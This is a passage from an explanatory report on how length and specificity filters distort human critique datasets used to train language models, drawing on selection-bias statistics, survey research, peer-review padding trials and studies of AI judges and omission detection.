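The covariance is positive if critiques with a high Y survive more often than others, and negative if they survive less often. In the tablet example, E[SY] is 80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.08, and E[S]E[Y] is 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.128, so the covariance is −0.048. Dividing by 0.64 gives −0.075, so the share of objections falls by 7.5 points, from 20% to 12.5%, matching the result from the first formula. The first formula is a special case of the second, where Y is 1 for critiques in the group and 0 for the rest.

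This derivation comes from *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018), a standard source on selection bias. Meng stresses that the result is exact and requires no assumption about how the data were selected. A rule that only mentions length will therefore change the average opinion in a dataset if length is correlated with opinion, as it was in Story-Critique.

The link between length and opinion can also be indirect. Suppose 30% of HelpSteer3's multilingual critiques and 10% of the others mentioned a rude tone, and in both groups these critiques were as long as the rest. The 350-character cut-off would still reduce them from 14.0% of the dataset to 12.6%, only because it removes a larger share of the multilingual critiques than of the others.

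Meng also splits the shift into three factors:

shift = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between survival and opinion, f is the retention rate and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion. For the tablet example, this gives −0.25 × 0.75 × 0.4 = −0.075 again. The middle factor grows as the filter gets stricter. It is 0.33 for a filter that keeps 90% of critiques and 3 for one that keeps 10%, so the same correlation shifts the average opinion nine times as far.

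### When a filter does no harm

A filter leaves the average opinion unchanged if a critique's chance of being kept is uncorrelated with the opinion it expresses. Discarding critiques at random does this, apart from chance variation. A length filter would too, if short and long critiques expressed the same opinions in the same proportions.

The condition has to hold separately for everything the developer wants to measure. Meng argues that data quality depends on the purpose, so the same dataset can be excellent for one and useless for another. A length filter might leave the share of critiques about arithmetic intact while halving the share of value objections. A filter that discards as many of the highest grades as of the lowest may leave the average unchanged while removing much of the disagreement.

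A shift is not necessarily harmful, either. The formula compares the surviving critiques with everything the developer collected, including spam. If spammers had pasted in the 120 objections that the length filter removed, the filtered figure of 12.5% would be closer to honest opinion than the original 20%. If Y records whether a critique is correct, filtering is meant to produce a positive covariance.

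Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, use a weaker condition for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot. They first assume that, within any one topic, whether a user leaves a rating is unrelated to whether the answer was good. The average rating within each topic is then unbiased, and only the mix of topics is wrong, which the developer can correct by weighting each topic by its true share. They call this assumption strong because dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, and their preferred model relaxes it. The rude-tone example meets the condition because length and complaints are unrelated within each part.

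Such weighting cannot make up for critiques removed by a hard cut-off. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) describes a general version, in which each surviving item is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of survival. Critiques below a minimum length have no chance of survival, so none are left to weight more heavily.

A developer cannot tell from the surviving critiques alone whether the condition holds. As Meng points out, S is 1 for all of them, so they contain no direct information about how S varies with Y. Morandi and Viswanathan had the same problem in a simulation where they took answers already scored by GPT-4 and hid most of the scores in a biased way. Statistical models given only the remaining scores missed the true average quality by 22 to 33 percentage points, while a model given rough outside information about how often users leave each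 kind of rating missed it by 4 to 13. A developer who has stored the rejected critiques can code a random sample of them for opinion and estimate the covariance directly.

### Why a larger dataset does not cure the bias

The formula for the shift does not include the number of critiques. If a developer collects a hundred times as many critiques and filters them in the same way, the retention rates and the error stay the same, but chance variation shrinks, so the wrong answer looks more certain.

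If the tablet answer receives 100 comments, 64 pass the filter and 8 of those are objections. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share of objections runs from about 4% to 21%, which includes the true 20%. With 100,000 comments, 64,000 pass, and the interval runs from 12.2% to 12.8%, which excludes it. A random sample of only 28 unfiltered comments would have the same typical error as these 64,000, and collecting more comments under the same filter would barely change that figure of 28.

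Surveys have produced errors of this kind on a national scale. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One, run through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 its estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people, and by May it was 17 percentage points too high. Another survey used a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses. Its confidence interval included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

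Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found the same pattern in a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. Before any weighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate of Donald Trump's vote no more accurate than one from 19 randomly chosen voters. The 88 respondents in Wyoming were equivalent to 17. Part of this error came from including respondents who did not vote.

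People chose whether to take part in these surveys, and the sample was a tiny fraction of the population. Chooi's survey reached between 2 and 6 of every 10,000 voters, which makes the middle factor in Meng's formula about 40 to 70. A correlation of −0.0044 was therefore enough to produce an error of roughly 11 points. A filter that keeps 64% of critiques would need a correlation of about −0.3 to produce the same error when opinion is evenly divided. Whether real filters produce correlations that large depends on how strongly length, specificity and effort correlate with what people say.

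## Is a longer critique a better one?

Developers who filter by length assume that people with more to say write more. For the shortest comments this is mostly true, as the "lol" and "haha" in Story-Critique suggest. Experiments on revision point the same way. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which describes a method for training models on written feedback, includes a test on maths problems that a model had failed in four attempts out of four. The researchers showed the model its wrong answers with one of three kinds of critique and had it try again:

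| Critique | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| A bare verdict that the solution is incorrect | 2.1% |
| The verdict plus the correct final answer | 2.0% |
| A step-by-step critique written by GPT-4o | 36.5% |

GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60% of the answers, and the last figure is a share of those. Even if all the others count as failures, the step-by-step critiques corrected 22%, about ten times as many as the bare verdicts. The long critiques also went through the reasoning, and the one printed in the paper explains the right method. The test is therefore good evidence that explanation helps, but it can't separate the effect of explanation from that of length. Adding the right answer to the verdict achieved nothing, which is a reason not to rely too much on brief corrections. The exact correction of the tablet answer is more useful than a verdict with the right answer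 added, because "90 minus 56 is 34" also shows which step was wrong.

Survey research suggests that, beyond some length, extra words add little content. *The Influence of Response Lines on Response Behavior* reports two studies in which people answered open questions with different numbers of lines to write on. More lines always produced longer answers, but the number of arguments rose only at first and then levelled off. May and Conoscenti (2016), in a presentation on text boxes in surveys, cite evidence that larger boxes drew more words but no new information. If the same is true of critiques, raising the minimum length from one word to ten may well add substance, while raising it from fifty to a hundred may mostly add words.

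### A randomised trial of padding

Peer reviews of scientific papers resemble critiques more closely than survey answers do. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, cite earlier work in which authors found longer reviews slightly more helpful, and in which journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations. Such correlations leave two explanations open: longer reviews may contain more, or readers may simply be impressed by length. The researchers tested the second explanation in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference:

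1. They picked ten papers and, at random, one review of each.
2. They wrote a longer version of each review without adding anything useful. They copied in the paper's abstract, repeated the summary in other sections, restated the heading of each text box as an opening sentence, and spelled out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The reviews grew from 200–300 words to 600–850, or from 268 to 755 on average.
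3. They recruited 458 people who had not seen these reviews before. Of these, 334 had served as reviewers at the conference and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of several papers.
4. Each participant received one paper with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random, and rated the review without knowing that the trial was about length.

The original reviews received a mean rating of 3.73 on a seven-point scale and the padded ones 4.29. Participants also rated four particular qualities on five-point scales, and padding raised all of them:

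| Quality | Increase in mean rating | Chance that the padded version rates higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (seven-point scale) | 0.56 | 64% |
| Coverage of the required aspects | 0.83 | 71% |
| Constructiveness | 0.37 | 60% |
| Support for its claims | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 57% |

The last column compares two randomly chosen ratings of the same review, one for each version, and counts a tie as half. With no effect, it would be 50%. The effect was largest for coverage, so participants apparently mistook repetition for thoroughness. Experience did little to prevent this, as the overall increase was 0.58 points among reviewers and still 0.39 among meta-reviewers.

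In the same study, Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 ordinary reviews. After allowing for lenient raters and chance, they estimated that the reviews' underlying quality had a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. The 0.56-point gain from padding was therefore roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation in quality.

The participants were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and their ratings had no consequences. The padding also nearly tripled the length of texts that were already long. Someone grading a 60-word comment on a chatbot's answer might notice filler more easily, so the size of the effect may differ for critiques.

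Even a small preference for length among graders would make a length filter harder to check. The obvious check is to have people grade samples of the critiques it kept and the critiques it dropped. Graders who favour length will give the kept critiques better grades even if those contain nothing extra, so the filter will seem to work.

Replacing human graders with a model does not remove the problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one was a longer version of the other with no new facts. Three of the judges leaned towards the longer version. They still picked a complete answer over a truncated one in 88 to 100% of cases, so they could recognise real differences. The prompts in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) tell judges of critiques not to let length influence them. A developer could check whether such an instruction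 works with a test like the one in *WarrantScore* (2026). That paper appended machine-written summaries to 1,000 peer reviews to see whether automatic measures of quality would give them the same scores as before.

### What else affects length

A critique's length depends partly on its subject, as the difference in length between HelpSteer3's coding and multilingual critiques suggests. Annotators' education and the device they type on can also affect length.

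Comment length also varies with sentiment. In Story-Critique, negative comments were twice as long as positive ones. Matiana and colleagues ran the same analysis on Writing Prompts, a dataset that includes readers' responses to short stories, and found negative comments only slightly longer. The gap evidently depends on the community. More of the comments in Writing Prompts were also positive, 67% compared with 32% in Story-Critique.

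The researchers conclude that Story-Critique's negative comments are more informative than its positive ones. This may be true, but they inferred it from length, so it can't be used as evidence that longer comments are more informative. The figures allow a rough estimate of how much a length filter would reduce the share of praise, assuming that lengths in both groups follow an exponential curve, with many short comments and progressively fewer long ones. Removing every comment shorter than the average positive one would keep 37% of the positive comments and 61% of the negative ones, reducing the positive share from 32% to 22%.

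A critique's length also depends on the kind of fault it describes. A reader can verify "90 minus 56 is 34" immediately, so the correction needs no supporting argument. An annotator who finds the tone cold has to explain what is cold about it and what would be warmer, because another reader might disagree. Serious faults can therefore take fewer words to explain than matters of taste. Some still need long critiques, since explaining why a program fails only on certain inputs can take a paragraph. These points are inferred from examples, as none of these studies compared the length of critiques with the severity of the faults they describe.

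### Length and authorship

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on critiques, though of arguments about subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety rather than chatbot answers. The researchers and a few colleagues rated 951 critiques by hand from 0 to 1 on how central the point it attacked was, how strong the attack was, and whether the critique was correct and clear. They also rated "dead weight", the portion of a critique that does nothing to criticise the argument, and gave an overall score.

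Two of the published critiques concern a joke argument that claims to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A 28-word critique, which received overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since reporting a moral belief is not the same as endorsing it. A critique of about 95 words locates the hidden moral claim in the second premise, and it received ratings of 0.95, 1 and 1. The longer critique is far better, but the short one would have made the right objection if it had said "Premise 2" instead of "Premise 1".

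A third critique, of an argument for approval voting, is more than 200 words long. The raters considered it almost entirely correct and free of unnecessary material, but gave it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, largely because it attacks a less central point.

Across the whole dataset, a critique's length is related to who wrote it. Cooper and colleagues say that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong. Models wrote 478 of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak. The raters were not shown who had written a critique, but it was often obvious. The researchers warn that a model could score well on the dataset by detecting such differences without judging the arguments.

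A length filter tuned on critiques by a few careful philosophers might pick out strong ones, because these philosophers wrote at length when they had a lot to say. Length gives no such signal when paid annotators write more to meet a minimum. The filter could even favour weak critiques in a collection that contains machine-written text, because models produce long comments easily. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), a study of aesthetic critiques, human critiques averaged 54 words, while one model averaged 281 when it had no guidance on length.

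### Do longer critiques lead to better revisions?

Ratings of critiques can be skewed by the bias that Goldberg and colleagues found, so a better test is whether an answer improves after a model uses the critique to revise it. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called WebLoop to write, critique and revise web pages, then ran the pages in a browser to see whether they worked. When they grouped WebLoop's critiques by length, the revised pages averaged 38.5 in the group with the shortest critiques and 54.0 in the group with the longest.

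For critics trained in other ways, the relationship was weaker or uneven. If length itself improved revisions, it should have helped those critics too. The researchers therefore think the benefit depends on how a critic structures and uses the extra text. They call the result descriptive because they did not control length. Their critic also had to comment on every requirement of a page, so critique length presumably depended partly on the task.

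Whether a critique identifies the cause of a problem can also matter. In the same study, two critiques of the same draft of a petition page correctly reported that signing was broken. Only one identified the error that disabled signing when the dialog opened, and the revision based on it worked. The other recommended a different change, which the model made without fixing the problem. Both critiques received the same score for diagnosis because that score only measured whether a critique was right about which requirements the page met.

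*Critique-GRPO* compares training results for critiques of different lengths. The accuracies below are averages over eight tests of maths, science and general reasoning. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Critiques used in training | Approximate length | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (numerical rewards only) | – | 41.2% |
| Bare verdict | 7 tokens | 44.6% |
| Verdict and correct answer | 15 tokens | 45.3% |
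| Step-by-step critique | 683 tokens | 47.1% |
| More detailed step-by-step critique | 2,079 tokens | 46.0% |

Critiques of seven tokens achieved more than half of the largest gain, although some of that improvement may have come from practice in revising rather than from the verdicts. Tripling the length of the step-by-step critiques lowered accuracy by about one point. The researchers suggest that important information is harder to extract from a longer text, but a difference this small could also be chance.

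Models or fixed templates produced the critiques in both studies, so the studies are indirect evidence about human critiques. Researchers could test the question directly by padding human critiques as Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews, giving the original and padded versions to the same model, and comparing its revisions.

### Measures of richness

In *Measuring the Response Quality of Open-Ended Questions in a Demographic Web Survey*, Xu, van den Bosch and colleagues (2026) argue that length and response time reveal too little about how rich and interpretable an answer is. They asked people about their uncertainty over having children, varied the wording of the questions, and used software to measure several features of the answers' linguistic complexity. Such features usually include variety of vocabulary and sentence structure. The wording of the questions affected aspects of complexity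 that the usual indicators missed. But part of the variation was due to the respondents themselves, so a filter based on such features might select for people who write in a complex way. It might also reject a critique that is simple but exact, such as the correction of the tablet answer.

Another approach, from information theory, uses a word's surprisal, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model gives that word in its context. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a fully predictable word has none. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2019), a study of surveys conducted by a chatbot, used bits to measure how much information an answer conveyed. Such a total tends to grow with the answer's length, so *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interviews, uses the average surprisal per word.

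Ranking critiques by total surprisal instead of average surprisal per word can reverse their order. Suppose the words in the exact correction average 8 bits and those in the style comment average 5. The 7-word correction then totals 56 bits and the 62-word style comment totals 310, so the style comment ranks higher by total but lower by average. However, a string of random words would also have a very high average. *What Makes a Good Response?* addresses this by treating surprisal as one of ten candidate measures and comparing each with how much an answer contributed to the findings of the study it came from.

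A score can also combine several qualities and still mostly measure length. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) describes a system that scores survey answers on length, specificity, self-disclosure and emotion. Its measure of self-disclosure relies on counting pronouns, and in 467 answers its correlation with length was 0.856. The two measures shared about 73% of their variance, so much of the information in the self-disclosure score was already in the length score.

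Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, compared length with five other measures of a peer review:

- the number of separate points it makes;
- the number of requests to the authors;
- the number of explicit references to the paper, such as "Fig. 1";
- how easily the authors could act on its comments, as scored by a model;
- how clearly the comments relate to particular parts of the paper, as scored by a model.

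All six measures were positively but imperfectly correlated, so length is a reasonable first estimate but misses some of what the other five capture. The average of all six correlated with human ratings of quality at 0.5 to 0.8. Some of that agreement may come from a shared bias towards length, since length is part of the average and human raters tend to favour it.

None of these measures can simply replace a word count in every dataset. *Using Apples and Oranges to Judge Quality* tested several quality indicators for answers to open-ended survey questions in Germany, Great Britain, the United States, Mexico and Spain. All of them were potentially biased between countries for linguistic and cultural reasons, and the bias varied by topic. The researchers recommend using several indicators together.

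### What a length filter tends to drop

The evidence is stronger for some kinds of critique than for others. If researchers measured a difference in length but didn't apply a filter and count the critiques it removed, the loss is calculated rather than observed.

| Tends to be dropped | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Empty remarks such as "lol" | Matiana and colleagues applied a cut-off and removed about 75,000 pairs, some of them for very short passages | How many of the removed comments were useless |
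| Praise | Positive comments in Story-Critique were half as long as negative ones | The loss at any particular cut-off, and whether other datasets have the same gap |
| Critiques on subjects with less to check | Multilingual critiques in HelpSteer3 were shorter than coding ones | The loss at any particular cut-off |
| Confirmations that an answer is right | Nothing directly | That they are short, because "correct" needs little explanation |
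| Terse factual corrections | Nothing directly | That they are short, from individual examples |

The two kinds of critique that have not been measured directly matter for training because they record whether an answer is true. A project that sets a minimum length in advance may still collect these critiques, but with padding. That may be why HelpSteer3's two comments praising the answer about destination weddings were just over the fifty-word minimum.

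Low-scoring texts are not necessarily worthless. Kuznetsov and colleagues read the lowest-scoring 1% of the peer reviews in their sample, ranked by the average of all six measures, and found that most were genuine reviews. The very lowest was a promise to add the review the next day, and some others contained placeholder text or a refusal to review.

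## Which errors and complaints are lost when only specific critiques are kept?

A critique can be specific by locating a fault, describing it or supplying the fix, and it may do one of these without the others. For example, "Look at the second number" locates the error in the tablet answer but doesn't describe it, and "It should be 34" supplies the right figure without explaining the mistake. A specificity filter has to require at least one of the three, and that choice determines which critiques are kept. The table applies each test to the four critiques of the tablet answer and to two more invented ones.

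| Critique | Locates the fault? | Describes it? | Supplies a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare verdict | No | No | No |
| The exact correction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The style comment | No, it concerns the whole answer | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| The value objection | Yes, the advice to count in secret | Yes | Yes |
| "It doesn't say what to do if the count is off." | No, the fault is missing text | Yes | Partly |
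| "Something about this bothers me." | No | No | No |

A filter that requires a location drops four of the six, while one that requires a description drops only the bare verdict and the unexplained unease.

### How much detail does a model need?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured what each extra degree of detail is worth to a model revising a faulty answer. They took 500 difficult questions, on subjects such as programming, maths and logic, with answers from a strong model. They then had another model plant errors of four types, making one faulty version of each answer per type:

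- Reversed cause. Inflation forced a central bank to raise interest rates, but the altered answer has the rise in rates forcing the inflation.
- Crucial omission. A database command for deleting inactive users loses the condition that they be inactive, so it deletes everyone.
- Swapped entity. The answer names the wrong software library.
- Reversed logic. An instruction to proceed only if the user is an administrator becomes one to proceed only if the user is not.

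The model that planted the errors also wrote three remarks about each one, in the style of a user typing in a hurry. For an omission, for example, "You forgot to import json" supplies the fix, "Seems like a step is missing" describes the problem, and "Doesn't work" reports only that a problem exists. A small and a large model then revised the faulty answers with and without these remarks. A judge model, given the right fix, checked whether each revision contained it. Its verdicts agreed well with human checkers' verdicts (a kappa of 0.81).

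| Feedback | Errors fixed by the small model | Errors fixed by the large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| A problem exists | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| What the problem is | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

These figures come from the paper's tables. The lower ones quoted earlier for the small model come from its text.

Filtering for remarks that supply the fix makes sense because they are clearly the most useful, but vaguer remarks also helped the small model. Telling it only that a problem existed achieved about a third of the gain from telling it the fix, and describing the problem achieved about half. The large model gained 3.4 points from the vaguest remarks, but that could be largely chance because the researchers tested the two vaguer levels on only 400 answers each.

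In *Critique-GRPO*, by contrast, bare verdicts achieved almost nothing. But the model there had already failed every problem four times, whereas a model can often find a planted error in an otherwise sound answer once it looks. A bare verdict therefore helps most when the model can find the fault itself. The verdict must also be correct. The remarks about planted errors always were, because their author knew what was wrong, but a real user who types "wrong" may be mistaken.

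In a separate breakdown by error type for the large model, where averages were somewhat lower, the vaguest remarks raised the repair rate by about 6 points for omissions, swapped entities and reversed logic. They lowered it by 5 points for reversed causes, but with about 100 answers per type, this drop may be due to chance. For omissions, even the vaguest remarks included some that named the kind of fault, such as "Incomplete".

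The experiment can't separate the value of locating a fault from the value of describing it, because the middle level includes both comments that locate a fault ("Check your if statement") and comments that describe one ("I think you mixed up cause and effect"). All four types of error are also small, local changes. When the researchers planted such errors in answers to creative writing requests, human checkers agreed that the change had spoiled the answer in only 59.4% of the cases they examined, compared with 92.2% for the technical questions. The main results exclude creative writing, so they can't show how much detail a model needs to repair a cold tone or a misleading emphasis.

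### Why judges often preferred the uncorrected answer

Developers commonly have a model act as a judge, comparing two answers and picking the better one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a judge to compare revisions written with feedback that contained the fix and revisions written without feedback. When the large model had written both, the judge preferred the one without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Some of these preferences were reasonable, because the large model often fixed the error without feedback and may have improved other things too. The researchers therefore separated out the 205 cases in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error. The judge chose the corrected answer in just 54.6% of them.

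The judge could recognise the planted errors when nothing else differed between two answers. It preferred the original answer to the altered version at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. Revisions differ in many ways, and those written without feedback contained more changes of style. To test whether polish was influencing the judge, the researchers had the large model revise again, with and without feedback, revisions that still contained the error. In the 123 cases where only the second revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it 34.2% of the time.

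Judges also did worse on errors they could not have fixed themselves. The large model judged pairs of revisions by the small model, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback.

This is a serious problem for a developer who keeps a critique only if a judge prefers the revision it led to. In the 205 cases above, that rule would discard 45% of the critiques, although each had produced the only corrected answer. In the corresponding cases with real user remarks, it would discard about two thirds. The rule would be most likely to discard critiques that tell a model something it could not have worked out, which are presumably the most worth collecting. It would more often keep critiques that ask for a smoother style.

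Agreement with human checkers shows that the judge is far more reliable when it is given the right fix, but the developer must then already know that the critique is correct. The experiment did not test judges that grade critiques directly for specificity or accuracy. They could have the same weakness, since a model that can't detect a fault may well grade a complaint about it as inaccurate.

### Is real user feedback too noisy for training?

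Liu and colleagues had reached a more sceptical conclusion with a similar comparison. They collected conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with an answer, and had a stronger model answer the question again, either from scratch or using the first answer and the user's complaint. A reward model given the complaint scored the version written with feedback higher in 48% of cases. When the reward model was given only the original question, this fell to 19%.

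They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time. The conversations came from the LMSYS and WildChat collections. The table gives the models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions.

| Model and conversations | MT-Bench: from scratch | MT-Bench: with feedback | WildBench: from scratch | WildBench: with feedback |
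|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback raised three of the four MT-Bench scores and lowered every WildBench score. Vicuna's WildBench score even fell below the 26.0 it had before training. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that WildBench questions state clearly what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. For example, if a user asks for a plot and later asks for a label on the vertical axis, the model learns from an answer that includes the label, though the original question never mentioned one.

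The later paper partly answers this by showing that feedback contains information a model can use to revise an answer, and that automatic comparisons can hide the benefit. This gives some reason to distrust the 48% and 19%, although those figures came from a reward model rather than the kind of judge Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested. They expect their findings to hold in training too, but they did not train any models. A GPT-4 judge scored both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so a preference for polish could have contributed to the losses on WildBench, but the later experiments don't establish whether it did.

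The later paper's test on real remarks also somewhat favours feedback, because it measures whether a revision addresses the user's remark, and only one of the two revisions was written using that remark. The planted errors avoid this problem because the right answer is known. Finally, Liu and colleagues trained on complaints of every kind, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed more than half of the real remarks. Both teams could be right if the harm comes mainly from the removed remarks.

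### Keeping only feedback that applies to everyone

Don-Yehiya and colleagues prompted a model to keep only remarks that would be relevant to anyone asking the same question. These included remarks about factual errors, flaws in logic, safety issues and missing crucial information. The prompt treated remarks as irrelevant if they were purely subjective, such as "I don't like your tone" and "Make it shorter", or if they depended on the user's own situation. The model kept 47.9% of the remarks.

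A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and could not assess the rest. The annotator used the same definitions as the model, so the review shows that the model followed the rule but not that the rule's cutoff is right.

The rule makes sense for the researchers' purpose, which was to find out whether feedback helps a model fix mistakes. As a general filter, it would remove most preferences by definition. The exact correction of the tablet answer would pass, but the style comment would probably fail because it is mainly about tone. The style comment is the only one of the four that meets a fifty-word minimum, so a project that used both filters would probably keep none of them.

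The model also filters each remark separately. If 400 out of 1,000 people found the tablet answer cold, it could classify each complaint as personal taste and drop all 400, although a complaint shared by so many people is a good reason to change the answer for everyone. Counting similar complaints before filtering would show how common they are.

Value objections fit neither of the rule's two categories well. "You shouldn't count a grown man's pills behind his back" doesn't identify a factual error, and it isn't a matter of taste like a wish for a shorter answer. A model might count it as a safety issue, because secret checking could damage the father's trust, or dismiss it as one person's opinion. If the model decides by how widely people share a value, it will dismiss objections from minorities more often. The paper does not report how many of the removed remarks were value objections.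 The researchers note that subjective feedback may still help adapt a model to individual users, which is a reason to store it separately instead of deleting it. Liu and colleagues leave open whose preferences a model should follow when users disagree.

### Omissions

An omission leaves no words in the answer to highlight, so translation researchers have needed special ways to mark one. Under the guidelines in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators mark omissions only in the source text and unsupported additions only in the translation. For *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of errors in translations into Chinese languages, annotators typed the missing words into the translation and then highlighted them. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023) describes a project in which annotators reviewed existing expert annotations and marked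 the omissions in the source text, after scoring at least 95% on a 100-item test.

OpenAI's annotators could likewise highlight the source passage when a summary left something out. When there is no source passage, as is often the case with answers to open questions, a filter that requires a highlighted fault removes every complaint about missing content. This would be a loss, because such complaints are as useful as others. In the planted-error experiment, the small model fixed 47.5% of omissions without feedback and 79.1% when told the fix, close to its averages across all four error types.

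The evidence on how often people notice omissions comes from medicine and is mixed. *For the record*, a review of software that turns medical consultations into notes, concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is missing. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors.

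Even experts miss many errors on a first reading. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review their own earlier annotations, and the translators added 30% more errors in one language pair and 41% more in the other. The researchers do not report how many of the added errors were omissions.

Models detect omissions much less accurately than visible errors. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one error, and tested eight ways of using a model to score notes against the consultation transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the sound note from the faulty one when the error was an addition or alteration, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Telling the judges to look for missing information as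 well helped little. Those that gave yes-or-no verdicts then flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones.

It worked better to have a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A single prompt that did this found 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound notes. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect text removed from a document, found that models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap, which also gave them something concrete to check.

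This suggests that a model used as a filter would treat two complaints about the same gap differently. If the complaint is "It doesn't say what to do if the count is off," the model can check the answer for that instruction. If it is only "Something is missing," the model has to answer the same open question that Fox and colleagues' judges answered badly, even though the complaint may be right.

Partial omissions are even harder to judge, for people as well as models. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) describes a patient who had dizziness and light-headedness but whose summary mentioned only light-headedness. Two annotators judged that the summary did not include the fact, and the third judged that it partially did. In the clinical notes, a passing mention of a fact often remained after its main statement was gone. The best of the eight judges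 did little better than chance on these notes (0.53), and the fact-by-fact checks also failed.

### Faults spread over a whole answer

Some faults in a story do not belong to any one sentence, such as two sentences in the wrong order. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged short stories in this way and two others, had eight models comment on them, and had people rate a sample of the comments from 0 to 1.

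| Damage to the story | Comment is specific to the story | Following it would repair the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated machine translation, which garbles the wording | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Two sentences swapped | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.81 | 0.37 |

The comments were about equally specific in all three cases, but they addressed the damage much less often when the fault was the story's order or a gap in it. A specificity filter would therefore have kept about the same proportion of each group, including comments that missed the point. Even GPT-4, the best of the eight models at finding the most serious problem, scored 0.94 for specificity but 0.76 for whether its suggestions would fix the story's biggest issue. The researchers conclude that models often make plausible, concrete suggestions about minor matters. The eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do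 better. Human critics may also have different habits, since people in the same study commented more on spelling, grammar and coherence, while models commented more on style and on material to add or remove.

Problems of tone and framing are also spread across an answer. No single word makes the tablet answer cold. An annotator who has to highlight the fault can either mark the whole answer, which a filter may reject as too broad, or pick one sentence to stand for the rest. A model revising the answer might then soften only that sentence. It is just as hard to highlight a framing problem, such as an answer treating the father as a suspect. Developers sometimes drop a whole category of such faults deliberately, as Shepherd did with comments on redundancy.

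A critique can point to a precise location and still be wrong. Riley and colleagues inserted false error marks at random places in translations, labelled them as major errors, and asked professionals to review all the annotations. A specificity filter would have kept all the false marks. The reviewers deleted most of them but left 13% unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and a few reviewers were responsible for much of this.

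### Complaints that people don't write down

People sometimes struggle with an answer but never mention the difficulty in a comment. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. In the study, 24 people carried out tasks on model-generated websites while software recorded their screens, then watched their recordings and wrote 341 critiques. A model that analysed 355 of the recordings for signs of confusion and for faults identified 585 problems. Some of these may be misreadings by the model, but the researchers also acknowledge that written feedback depends on people's motivation and their ability to describe usability problems.

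They also collected critiques from two kinds of AI agent. One used the sites as a person would, and the other read only the source code. The table shows the share of each source's critiques that concerned particular parts of a site. Some categories are left out, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| | Recordings of people | People's written critiques | Agent using the site | Agent reading the code |
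|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of critiques | 585 | 341 | 544 | 2,979 |
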